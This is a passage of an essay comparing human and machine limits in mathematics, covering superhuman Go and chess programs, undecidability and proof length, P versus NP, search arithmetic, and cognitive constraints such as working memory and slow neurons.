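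A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the world number one, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes Ke's verdict that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Zero had learned entirely by playing against itself, starting from the rules.

AlphaGo Zero's 89–11 score against Master corresponds to a lead of about 360 Elo points. Master's lead over Ke Jie therefore understated how far play could improve beyond the best human by at least that much, as became clear within the year. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Ke Jie may also be an underestimate, because AlphaGo Zero was only the best player anyone had built by then.

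*Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero is rated 5,185 and that no human has exceeded 3,900. Taken literally, that 1,285-point gap means a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600. A gap that large can only be measured through games between programs, because people would lose almost every game. The estimate therefore depends on the assumption that a program's results against other programs predict its results against people.

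Handicap games avoid that assumption, but few have been played in public. In 2019 Lee Sedol played two games against the South Korean program HanDol with a two-stone handicap, winning one and losing the other. Strong players usually estimate that today's programs could give a top professional two or three stones, though no long match has settled it.

That would account for most or all of the three-stone gap that professionals had estimated between themselves and perfect play. Their estimate could still be roughly right if the programs are nearly perfect, but it was never good evidence. Professionals could compare themselves only with one another, and they had learned from the same books and teachers, so they would all have missed a mistake they shared. The same caution applies when leading mathematicians judge how close their own field is to its limit.

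### What happened once professionals had a stronger teacher

Programs stronger than any professional can also be used to grade old games. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used the Go program KataGo to analyse more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. The researchers looked at the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, KataGo chose its own and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The researchers subtracted the difference, in percentage points, from 100. If KataGo's move would win 52 per cent of the time and the professional's 49 per cent, the professional's move scored 97.

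The quality of professional Go play hardly changed from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply almost as soon as professionals had a stronger player to study. The long plateau was therefore not the human limit, though a professional in 2015 could reasonably have concluded that it was.

Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that produced a sequence nobody in their records had played before. After 2016 these new moves came earlier in the game and were much better. After adjustment for differences between players and for how far the game had gone, new moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6. New moves had previously been about 0.6 points worse than other moves on average, but afterwards the difference was less than 0.1.

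Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves. If the gains simply added up, an improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move would raise a player's chance of winning by about 18 percentage points against an opponent who had not improved.

Perhaps the professionals had merely memorised the programs' moves. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They removed the 40 per cent or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The rest had improved too.
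- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99 per cent of games had left every recorded sequence, yet moves 21 to 50 also got better.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move, where a memorised sequence would be no help. Those replies improved as well.

These tests make pure memorisation very unlikely, but KataGo, the program used to grade the moves, is closely related to the programs that professionals studied. If professionals picked up those programs' preferences, including any mistaken ones, KataGo would score that as progress too. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often professionals and a program of this type choose the same move. I doubt that shared preferences explain most of the improvement, since the programs win so overwhelmingly, but the size of the gain is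 less certain than its direction.

*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that gives better evidence that the programs caused the improvement. Go players serving in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, didn't improve significantly while their peers did. The same review reports that Choi and colleagues found that the gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained more. This new plateau is no better evidence of a human limit than the old one was.

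### Teaching world champions AlphaZero's ideas

Most professionals learn from a program by looking at which move it would play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the ideas behind the moves of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also taught itself chess. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished the plans it chose from the ones it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

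They then kept a concept only if examples of it helped a weaker version of AlphaZero to find the right move in new positions. This test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They dropped 27 per cent of the rest because those patterns fitted human games as well as they fitted AlphaZero's.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. One went from none out of 12 to five. The one who started best improved least, from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

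In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked a pawn move beside the black king, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later and still have the better position, a sacrifice that would otherwise lose. Each idea in the plan was familiar to strong players, but the combination went against what they had learned about developing pieces and keeping the queen.

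If the grandmasters really learned these ideas, some of the gap between people and machines in chess is knowledge that people can learn from a few examples, without more speed or memory. But the experiment is only weak evidence for that, because it had four participants and no comparison group, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may just have primed the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Even after studying AlphaZero's solutions, the grandmasters got more than half of the new puzzles wrong.

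## What limits every mathematician, human or machine

Every position in checkers, chess or Go has a best possible result, even if nobody knows it. Mathematics has no opponent or final score, so it isn't obvious that it has an optimum. The nearest equivalent of perfect play would be a method that correctly determines whether any given mathematical statement is true. In the 1930s, logicians proved that no person or computer following fixed rules can do this.

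### Why no list of axioms is enough

The proof is easiest to follow if we start with computer programs. Some programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict which will happen in every case. Suppose someone wrote such a predictor. We could then write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code and does the opposite of what it predicts. If the prediction is "finishes", the second program loops forever, and if the prediction is "runs forever", it stops. The predictor is wrong either way, so a perfect one can't exist.

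A method for deciding which statements have proofs would give us a perfect predictor of whether programs finish. If a program finishes, we can prove that it does by running it and writing down every step. So as long as the axioms don't lead to anything false, we could use the method to check whether the statement "this program finishes" has a proof, and that would settle whether the program finishes. Since perfect predictors are impossible, no method can correctly decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. Logicians call provability *undecidable*.

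A computer can list all proofs one after another, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* explains. But if it is looking for a proof that doesn't exist, it will run forever, and no general method can tell whether a given search will end.

*Incompleteness* follows from the same argument. Suppose a computer could recognise the axioms on some list, and we could prove every true statement about whole numbers from them, and no false ones. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about whole numbers, so for any program there would be a proof either that it finishes or that it doesn't. We could search through the proofs until we found it, which would again give us a perfect predictor, and that is impossible. So if a computer can recognise the axioms and they lead to nothing false, some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved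 from them.

Kurt Gödel had proved this in 1931, before Turing, by constructing a true statement that the axioms cannot prove. He translated statements about proofs into statements about numbers, and built one that amounts to "there is no proof of this statement from these axioms". If there were a proof, the statement would be false, and the axioms would have proved a falsehood. So if the axioms are sound, the statement has no proof and is therefore true. A system is *consistent* if its axioms never lead to a contradiction. Gödel's second theorem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives alongside the first, is that a consistent system with enough arithmetic in it cannot prove its own consistency.

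Some of the truths that a set of axioms can't prove are not themselves about proofs. Take a whole number, write it using powers of 2 (including in the exponents), replace every 2 with a 3, and subtract 1. Then write the result using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1, and so on. Starting from 3, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has more than 121 million digits. Goodstein's theorem is that every starting number eventually leads to 0. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, give it as an example of a theorem that mathematicians can prove in set theory but not in *Peano arithmetic*, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

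If a truth can't be proved from a list of axioms, mathematicians can add it as a new axiom, but some other truth will be unprovable from the longer list. With unlimited resources, the most a mathematician could do with a given list is prove everything that follows from it, and no list is best because each can be extended. Gödel, and later the set theorist Hugh Woodin, hoped that mathematicians could find the right further axioms. The incompleteness theorems don't rule that out, although no list will be complete.

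The optimum is better defined when resources are limited. A computer with a fixed amount of memory can hold only finitely many different programs. Given a finite list of statements and a time limit, at least one program proves as many of them as any other. Such a program is optimal for that computer and list, though nobody could find one by trying every program.

### Short statements with enormous proofs

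Undecidability also means that we can't calculate how long to search for a proof. If we could calculate from any statement a maximum length for its shortest proof, we could check every string of symbols up to that length. That would let us decide whether the statement has a proof, which undecidability rules out. So any rule for calculating a maximum will give too low a number for some provable statements.

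The length of the shortest proof also depends on the axioms. In 1936 Gödel compared a series of systems, each stronger than the one before. The first is Peano arithmetic, the second adds reasoning about sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. He claimed that some theorems of each system have much shorter proofs in the next, with no computable limit on how much shorter. According to Buss's *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (2021), Gödel never gave a proof of this. Andrzej Mostowski proved it in 1952 for length measured in symbols, and Buss proved a version in 1994 for length measured in steps, the measure Gödel had meant.

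A variation on Gödel's self-referring statement shows how this can happen. A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol zeros. Consider this statement: "There is no proof of this statement in Peano arithmetic with fewer than a googolplex symbols." If there were a proof that short, the statement would be false, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So the statement is true. It also has a proof in Peano arithmetic, because one could check every string with fewer than a googolplex symbols and find that none is a proof. Writing out that check takes more than a googolplex symbols. The argument in this paragraph is only a few lines long, and it becomes a short formal proof if we add the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

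That statement is artificial, but Harvey Friedman found more natural ones, including one about sequences of branching diagrams called trees. It has a short proof in the next system up, but the length of its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic exceeds the number we get by starting at 1 and raising 2 to the power of the current number a thousand times. The first four results are 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and the fifth has 19,729 digits.

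A mathematician stuck on a problem may therefore need better axioms more than extra time, and working faster would not make up for choosing the wrong ones. People and machines can both adopt stronger axioms, but they risk choosing some that contradict one another. It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Most known examples came from logicians who were searching for them, and nobody can tell just by looking at an open problem whether it has a short proof that everyone has missed or only a gigantic one.

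### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

Mathematicians can ignore proofs too long for anyone to write down. In March 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how hard it is to find the shorter ones. Given a statement and a number *n*, a machine can always determine whether the statement has a proof of *n* symbols by trying every string of that length. Gödel (1956) wanted to know how quickly the number of steps has to grow with *n* for the best possible machine and the hardest statements.

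He thought it quite possible that the number of steps grew only in proportion to *n* or *n*². If so, he wrote, machines could do all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions except choosing the axioms. The mathematician would pick an *n* so large that if the machine found nothing, there would be no point in thinking more about the problem. Von Neumann died less than a year after entering hospital that spring, and according to Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions*, he never replied.

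The letter came to light around 1989. Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, describes its question as arguably the first formulation of P versus NP. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly confirm a yes answer if it is given the right evidence. Gödel's problem is in NP because a computer can quickly check a proof of *n* symbols, but that doesn't mean it can find one quickly.

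Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*, proved that deciding whether a statement has a short proof is *NP-complete*, so a quick method for it would give a quick method for every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. This is true even in propositional logic, the simple logic of "and", "or" and "not", because statements can encode puzzles. For example, one can write a logical statement that has a short proof exactly when a map has a round trip through all its cities shorter than 1,000 kilometres. The proof is in effect the route together with a check of its length. Anyone who could always find short proofs quickly could therefore also solve the travelling salesman problem quickly.

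If P equals NP, there is a method for finding proofs whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the proof's length, *n*, but that power could be large. If the time grew as *n*², a proof of a million symbols would take a trillion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second would finish in about 17 minutes. If it grew as *n*²⁰, the same proof would take 10^120 steps, and Gödel's machine would be useless even though P equalled NP.

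Nearly all specialists believe that P and NP are different, though nobody has proved it. Buss argues against Gödel's optimism from the premise that discovering mathematical truths is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and that some of this difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. If so, no practical method can answer all such questions. This seems a sensible reason to doubt Gödel, but it can't help us judge how far machines could go, because it already assumes that mathematics is hard for them.

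If P and NP differ, every quick method fails on some statements. The difference alone doesn't determine how many statements a method fails on, or whether a mathematician would want to prove any of them.

### How much speed adds to a search

Suppose a proof is *D* steps long, with *b* possible moves at each step. A blind search has to try about $b^D$ lines of reasoning. With 10 choices per step, a machine 10^15 times faster can go only 15 steps deeper, because each extra step multiplies the work by 10. If good judgement cuts the choices to 2, the same speedup adds about 50 steps, since 2^50 is about 10^15.

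In general, a searcher who can try $T$ lines gets to a depth of

$$D=\frac{\log T}{\log b}$$

The table compares a slow searcher, who can try a million lines, with one 10^15 times faster. An average of 1.1 choices per step means that nine steps in ten have one plausible continuation and the tenth has two.

| Choices per step | Depth, slow searcher | Depth, fast searcher | Steps gained by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
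| 10 | 6 | 21 | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 145 | 507 | 362 |

A slow searcher with the judgement to discard eight of ten options at each step gets almost as deep as one that considers all ten but runs a hundred trillion times faster. Speed also helps more when judgement is good, so a fast machine with good judgement has an advantage that neither quality would give it alone. Choosing correctly between the two remaining options takes one bit of guidance, the unit in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers informally measures a problem's difficulty.

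But judgement is sometimes wrong, and small error rates compound over the steps of a search, as they do in a proof. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that computer provers can miss a correct argument by discarding too many options, and may then have to find a longer one.

Better search methods also reduce the work. One is to search forwards from the axioms and backwards from the goal until the two searches meet. With 10 choices at each step in either direction, a 20-step proof then takes about 20 billion lines instead of 100 billion billion, if there is enough memory to store the results from both ends. Another is to guess milestones, which is most of what people mean by having an idea for a proof. If somebody correctly guesses every tenth line of a 100-step proof, filling the gaps takes ten searches of ten steps each, or about 10^11 lines instead of 10^100.

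The other way to reach further is to make the proof shorter. Mathematicians do this by *abstraction*, treating a complicated construction as a single object with a name. Writing one million from zero takes a million symbols using only the symbol for "the next number after", but seven in ordinary digits. Definitions built on other definitions save far more. Barkeshli and colleagues report that the longest proof in Mathlib in October 2025 was about 600 lines, but would be about 10^104 lines if written out in Lean's most basic terms, which is too long even for a machine a billion times faster than a person to read.

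Each new definition or theorem also adds to the choices at every step of a proof. Suppose a larger library raises the choices from 10 to 20 and shortens a proof from 30 steps to 15. The search falls from 10^30 lines to about 3 × 10^19. If the library shortens the proof only to 24 steps, the search grows to more than 10^31 lines. Choosing what to define therefore takes judgement too.

Abstraction also affects how much mathematics 15 extra steps can cover. They might not complete one line of a textbook if each step applies a single rule of logic, but they could be a career's work if each is a substantial theorem.

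### What people can do in principle

People have made several well-known arguments about how humans compare with machines without measuring either. Gödel gave the most careful one in a 1951 lecture, where he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He considered everything that a human mathematician with unlimited time who never made a mistake could prove about whole numbers. If no machine could list exactly those statements, the mind surpasses every machine. If some machine could, his incompleteness theorem applies to the list, so some truths are missing from it and no human could ever prove them. Gödel was inclined to think that the mind surpasses machines, but he didn't claim to have proved it.

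The philosopher Peter Koellner (2018) gave this disjunction a formal setting in which the proof works. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel’s Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose’s Theses*, objects that its central notions are so vague that every interesting version is "practically meaningless, or obviously false". A mathematician who lives forever and never errs is certainly hard to define, since we would have to decide which human weaknesses to remove. Even if the disjunction is true, it doesn't help us estimate how much room for improvement remains, because it concerns what people could prove in unlimited time, and even the best living mathematician has only a few decades.

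The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine is equivalent to a human mind, and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* sets out Lucas's reasoning. A machine that produces theorems of arithmetic has a limited number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so it is equivalent to a formal system. That system has a Gödel statement, which the machine can't prove. But according to Lucas, we can see that the statement is true, so we can do something the machine can't, and the same reasoning applies to any machine.

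But we can see that the Gödel statement is true only if we know that the system is consistent. Without that knowledge, we can prove only that the statement is true if the system is consistent, and the machine can prove that too. Hilary Putnam had made this objection to similar arguments in 1960. We have good reason to believe that a simple system like Peano arithmetic is consistent, but a formal system that matched all of a mathematician's abilities would be far too complicated for anyone to be sure. People also contradict themselves, so such a system might not be consistent. Most logicians reject the argument, and I think they are right. In any case, mathematicians rarely prove theorems by thinking about Gödel statements.

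The physicist David Deutsch argues that no machine could have thoughts that are permanently beyond us. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out any program, so people are universal computers. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he adds that people can understand anything that can be understood. On his view, a machine could surpass us only in speed and memory, and we can build tools that supply both.

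In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people couldn't necessarily understand something just because it is computable. Gwern grants that an ant with billions of years and galaxies of notebooks might in some sense understand human civilisation, but there will never be such an ant. The understanding would also be in the notebooks, and Gwern asks how the ant would know how to use them. Deutsch could fairly reply that people, unlike ants, create explanations. But time would still be a problem. A single chip of the kind that runs language models does roughly 10^15 simple operations a second, which would take a person doing one a second about 32 million years.

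Universality also leaves out judgement. Two universal computers can run the same programs, but they will get very different results if one runs a program that leaves 2 choices per step and the other runs one that leaves 10. Deutsch would answer that people can learn the better program. That is plausible when somebody can put the program into words or teach it by example, as researchers tried to do when they showed AlphaZero's ideas to chess grandmasters. It is much less plausible if the judgement depends on billions of numbers that nobody can summarise. So a machine that differed from people only in speed and memory could still be far better at mathematics, because its memory could hold judgement that people can't.

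### From hard problems to a low ceiling

Some writers have used complexity theory to argue that machines can't get far ahead of people. Gwern reconstructs the argument mainly from essays by the technologist Ramez Naam. In this reconstruction, most of the problems an intelligent agent needs to solve, including theorem proving, belong to complexity classes where the work grows explosively with the size of the problem. Even the best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, and gains only slightly from doing so.

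The first premise concerns exact answers in the worst case. The travelling salesman problem is a standard example of a hard problem, yet Gwern notes that computers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 per cent too long. Untrained people's routes through a hundred or so points were about 11 per cent too long. The problem's complexity class is the same for people and computers, so it cannot explain this difference in performance.

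Gwern also argues that solving a slightly larger problem can bring a much larger reward. A small edge on each move nearly guarantees victory in a long game of chess, and a racehorse needs to win by only a fraction of a second. He adds that machines can use more hardware, and that complexity theory leaves out differences in speed between computers by design. He quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that machines would need only better rules of thumb than ours to outdo us, not a fast way to solve every NP problem.

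Some of these replies work better for logistics than for mathematics. Mathematicians can use methods that work only on average, or that rely on chance, because they can check a proof however they found it. But the best results on millions of cities depended on accepting nearly right answers, which mathematicians can't do.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Complexity no bar to AI* objects that complexity is still a decent guide to difficulty, especially for approximate answers to typical cases. Keith Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, argues that hardness is a firmer basis than intuitions about intelligence for judging what AI can and cannot do. Cryptography supports them. A computer can multiply two random 300-digit primes in an instant, but no existing computer can recover them from the product by any publicly known method. Hard cases like these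 are easy to produce, so they aren't just curiosities, and a machine with excellent mathematical judgement might do no better on them than we do.

Even so, hardness limits how much extra speed helps on a problem more than it limits how far one solver can outperform another. Go in its general form is at least as hard as every problem in NP, and programs still beat the world's best players. To conclude from hard worst cases that machines can't go far beyond people, one would have to show that people already choose among the possible steps about as well as any solver could, and complexity theory has no result about that.

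It would help to know whether open problems are more like road maps, where structure makes a good search possible, or products of random primes. Barkeshli and colleagues think the mathematics people care about is unusually easy to compress with definitions, which would make it more like the maps. But they acknowledge a selection effect, since the long proofs we know are the ones people could find.

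## What limits the human brain in mathematics

The long proofs we know may be only the ones human brains could find. Human mathematicians face the same undecidable questions and hard searches as any machine. They also have slow neurons and can hold only a few ideas in mind at a time, and their brains evolved for other purposes.

### Slow neurons and ten bits a second

Neurons communicate by sending each other brief electrical pulses. Even the fastest rarely send more than a few hundred a second. In *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (2003), Peter Lennie calculated from the brain's energy supply that neurons in the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can average only about one pulse every six seconds. Transistors in a computer chip can switch billions of times a second.

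In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that the brain has time for only about 100 steps in a row when it recognises a picture, because recognition takes about half a second and a neuron takes around five thousandths of a second to respond. The brain succeeds because billions of neurons work at once. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019), a study of how people gather knowledge, cites Ralph Merkle's 1989 estimate that the whole brain performs between 10^12 and 10^15 logical operations a second.

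The upper figure roughly matches the computing power of a single chip of the kind that runs language models, so the brain isn't obviously short of total computing power. But the steps of a proof mostly have to be done in order, and working in parallel helps least with that kind of task.

Behaviour is slow too. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, 2024) estimates that people act on only about 10 bits of information a second, while their senses take in roughly a billion. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and English text carries only about one bit per character because much of it is predictable. Champions at memorising a shuffled pack of cards reach about 18 bits a second.

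The estimate counts only choices that change the result of the task. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder doesn't. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in 2025 that this leaves out most of what the brain does, such as the constant adjustments that keep a walking person upright. Their objection is a good one against using 10 bits a second as a figure for the whole brain, but it matters less for mathematics, where the work is mostly deliberate.

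A more serious problem with applying the figure to mathematics is that it measures the decisions people make, not the work of reaching them. A proof that requires 1,000 choices between two equally plausible options contains 1,000 bits. At 10 bits a second, a mathematician who already knew what to choose could make all the choices in under two minutes. Real proofs take months because the mathematician doesn't know what to choose and spends most of that time on options that turn out to be wrong.

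The slow rate is a bigger handicap in reading. A book of 100,000 words contains about 600,000 bits, which would take about 17 hours to read at 10 bits a second. Someone who read two books a week for 70 years would finish 7,280. Mathematical Reviews, the American Mathematical Society's database, adds more than 100,000 publications a year, so nobody can read more than a small fraction of the subject, and mathematicians may never see the paper containing the theorem they need.

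### About four things at once

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the capacity of working memory at seven items, give or take two. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued that this was too high, because people had been repeating the items to themselves or grouping them. When experimenters prevented both, people usually remembered three to five. Some psychologists now think of working memory as a resource that people spread more thinly over more items, rather than a fixed number of slots, but the limit is about the same.

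An item can be large, however. William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master put about 16 pieces back correctly, and a beginner about four. When the pieces stood in random places, the master's advantage almost disappeared. The master could hold no more items than the beginner, but each item could be a familiar group of pieces. Mathematicians do much the same when they recognize a page of conditions as one familiar kind of object.

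Graeme Halford and colleagues (*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, 2005) tested how many variables people can relate to one another. They asked academics and graduate students to interpret graphs in which the effect of one variable depended on others. For example, people might prefer chocolate cake to carrot cake more strongly when the cakes are fresh, and freshness might matter more if the cakes are iced. A correct answer required considering all the variables together. Accuracy and speed fell significantly between three variables and four, and with five the participants did no better than guessing.

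The participants could see the graphs while they answered, so forgetting the data can't explain the failures. This supports Towell's objection about notebooks and suggests his figure of seven was too high.

Expertise helps here as well, but combining several quantities into one hides how they relate. Halford's example is speed, which depends on distance and time. Someone can free some mental room by treating speed as a single quantity, like the position of a needle on a dial, but while they do, they can't see how it would change if the distance doubled. Similarly, a mathematician who packs a construction into one symbol has to unpack it whenever the problem depends on its internal structure.

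The strain is familiar to mathematicians. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, told The Washington Post's *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (2026) that some of his proofs had been mentally taxing because he had to keep so many things in mind and make them fit together. He thinks AI has a definite advantage there. He was praising his employer's system, but his description of the strain agrees with the experiments.

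### Older circuits put to new use

Writing and algebra are only a few thousand years old, too recent for evolution to have built special circuits for them. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene proposes that education adapts circuits that evolved for similar purposes, a process he calls *neuronal recycling*. Reading takes over part of the visual system that would otherwise recognise things like faces and objects. Arithmetic builds on a rough sense of quantity, which lets people tell 10 dots from 20 easily but 19 from 20 only with difficulty.

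Evidence for that rough sense comes from the Mundurukú, an Amazonian people whose language has number words only up to about five. Pierre Pica, Dehaene and colleagues (2004) found that the Mundurukú could compare and add large groups of dots approximately, but had trouble with exact subtraction once the numbers passed four or five.

Animals may share some of these abilities. *Monkeys might share our instincts for math* (Brookshire, 2026) describes scientists testing monkeys with games about mathematics and shapes, including some that children designed. The Russian news site onana.ru (*Исследование*) reports a similar experiment in which baboons and macaques at an American zoo matched shapes on a touchscreen about as well as young children did. But in 2021 Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues found that people, including some with no schooling, picked out an odd shape more easily when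 the others were regular, like squares. The baboons they tested showed no such advantage, even after a lot of training.

Marie Amalric and Dehaene (2016), in *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians*, scanned the brains of 15 professional mathematicians and 15 other academics of similar standing. Participants listened to statements about advanced mathematics or general knowledge, thought about each for four seconds, and judged whether it was true, false or meaningless.

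When the mathematicians thought about mathematics, activity rose in a network of frontal, parietal and temporal regions on both sides of the brain. The network was much the same for algebra, analysis, geometry and topology. It lay mostly outside the regions that handle language and general knowledge, and it overlapped with the regions that respond to simple numbers and formulas in everyone. The other academics didn't show this pattern when they heard the mathematical statements. A nearby region also responded less to faces in the mathematicians than in the other academics, perhaps because it had adapted to formulas.

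This is good evidence that advanced mathematics uses a network with roots in number and space, and doesn't simply extend language. It is less informative about limits, because judging a statement in four seconds is very different from spending a year on a proof, and a region active for both arithmetic and topology may do different things in each case. A circuit that evolved for older tasks could also still work well for advanced mathematics.

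### The argument from evolution

Jules Jacobs, in *How good are humans at mathematics?* (2023), argues that people are "incredibly stupid", and worse still at mathematics. He reasons that intelligence rises slowly over millions of years until some species can just about build a civilisation, which then develops too quickly for evolution to add much more. Our species existed for hundreds of thousands of years before building one, and Jacobs infers that we are barely intelligent enough to do it.

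Jacobs's other two arguments concern the design of the brain. The first is that physics surely allows neurons that fire a hundred times faster, since transistors are faster still, and it also allows larger brains. The second is that evolution selected very little for mathematical ability. We can do mathematics only because skills that helped our ancestors survive, such as recognising patterns, happen to be useful for it. Jacobs thinks that even a brain of the same size would be much better at mathematics if evolution had adapted it for that.

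In 2026, Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, similarly compared mathematicians to human climbers. The best climbers amaze other people, but they look much less impressive next to a gibbon, whose long arms and hooked hands are suited to living in trees.

Jacobs's argument about civilisation is the weakest of the three. Farming began independently in several parts of the world within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that climate or small populations had delayed it, not a lack of intelligence. And even if we are barely above the minimum intelligence for civilisation, we could be either close to the maximum for mathematics or far below it.

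The argument from physics shows that there is room to improve on the brain, but speed adds little to a search without good judgement about which steps to try. If every step offers ten choices, someone whose neurons were a hundred times faster could look only two steps further in the same time.

We can't tell whether people are far from optimal at a skill just from knowing that evolution didn't select for it. Reading is one such skill that may not be far from optimal. Adults silently read about 240 words a minute, faster than people usually talk, so reusing visual circuits for reading doesn't seem to hold them back much. Marion Tinsley's checkers may be another example. But people multiply far more slowly than even a cheap calculator.

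The comparison with climbing is persuasive because we can watch a gibbon climb. In mathematics, the evolutionary argument removes a reason to expect people to be near the optimum, but it doesn't show how far from it they are. Jacobs wrote in 2023 that language models couldn't yet do mathematics, but that they only needed to guess promising steps well enough to make a search manageable. He expected AI to surpass people soon, and his forecast has been more accurate than his premises could justify.

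Differences between people are better evidence that some headroom exists. Unlike skill at drawing short routes, mathematical ability varies enormously. The best living mathematician is the best of about eight billion people, most of whom never had the chance to learn advanced mathematics, so that person is unlikely to be the best that a brain could be. The mathematician David Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, says that mathematicians rely on strange mental techniques that never reach the curriculum. If he is right, some of the headroom is due to poor teaching rather than biology.

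### The case that the limits help

The neuroscientist Sneha Aenugu (2026), in *Mathematics for and by Human Cognition*, argues that a small working memory is partly an advantage, because it pushes mathematicians to invent better concepts. Suppose someone has to find the right concept among $N$ and can compare only $C$ at a time. They can put the concepts into groups of $C$, put those groups into larger groups, and so on. The search then starts at the top and chooses one group at each level. The number of comparisons grows roughly as

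$$C\log_C N$$

With 10,000 concepts and groups of four, the formula gives about 26.6 options to consider. The number of levels must be whole, so a real search would need seven levels with at most four options each, or at most 28 options. Searching the concepts one by one could mean considering all 10,000.

| Group size | Levels | Most options considered |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 28 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
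| 4 | 7 | 28 |
| 10 | 4 | 40 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |

Four is close to the best possible group size, which suits human working memory. But the saving comes from the grouping, so a machine with room for 10,000 items could also use groups of four, and it would still have the extra memory for problems that don't divide as neatly.

The calculation also assumes that somebody has already built the hierarchy, which has more than 3,300 groups in this example, and that the searcher can tell which group to open. A searcher who picks the right group nine times in ten will get all seven choices right only about 48 per cent of the time.

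Aenugu's more interesting idea concerns when to stop searching and look for a new concept. She calls a *bottleneck* a period in which continued effort brings less and less progress. People experience it as tedium if the work is repetitive, or as frustration if their attempts keep failing. Neither feeling produces a new concept, but both are evidence that the present method is expensive. Looking for a new one is worthwhile when

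$$\text{cost of finding it}+\text{cost of solving with it}<\text{cost of carrying on}$$

where each cost is the solver's best estimate.

One of Aenugu's examples is logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Their inventor, John Napier, complained in 1614 that nothing was more tedious than long multiplications and divisions. He had spent about 20 years developing logarithms. If that came to 40,000 hours, and his tables cut a typical multiplication from five minutes to one, they would have saved as much time as he spent after 600,000 multiplications. One person would probably not do that many in a career, but Europe's astronomers and navigators shared the benefit. Aenugu therefore gives most weight to concepts that people can reuse across many problems.

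Her other cases include the equation of the fifth degree. Mathematicians had general formulas for the first four degrees but kept failing to find one for the fifth. Eventually they stopped looking for the solutions and studied the ways of swapping them around. This led to group theory, now the standard mathematics of symmetry, and explained why no such formula exists.

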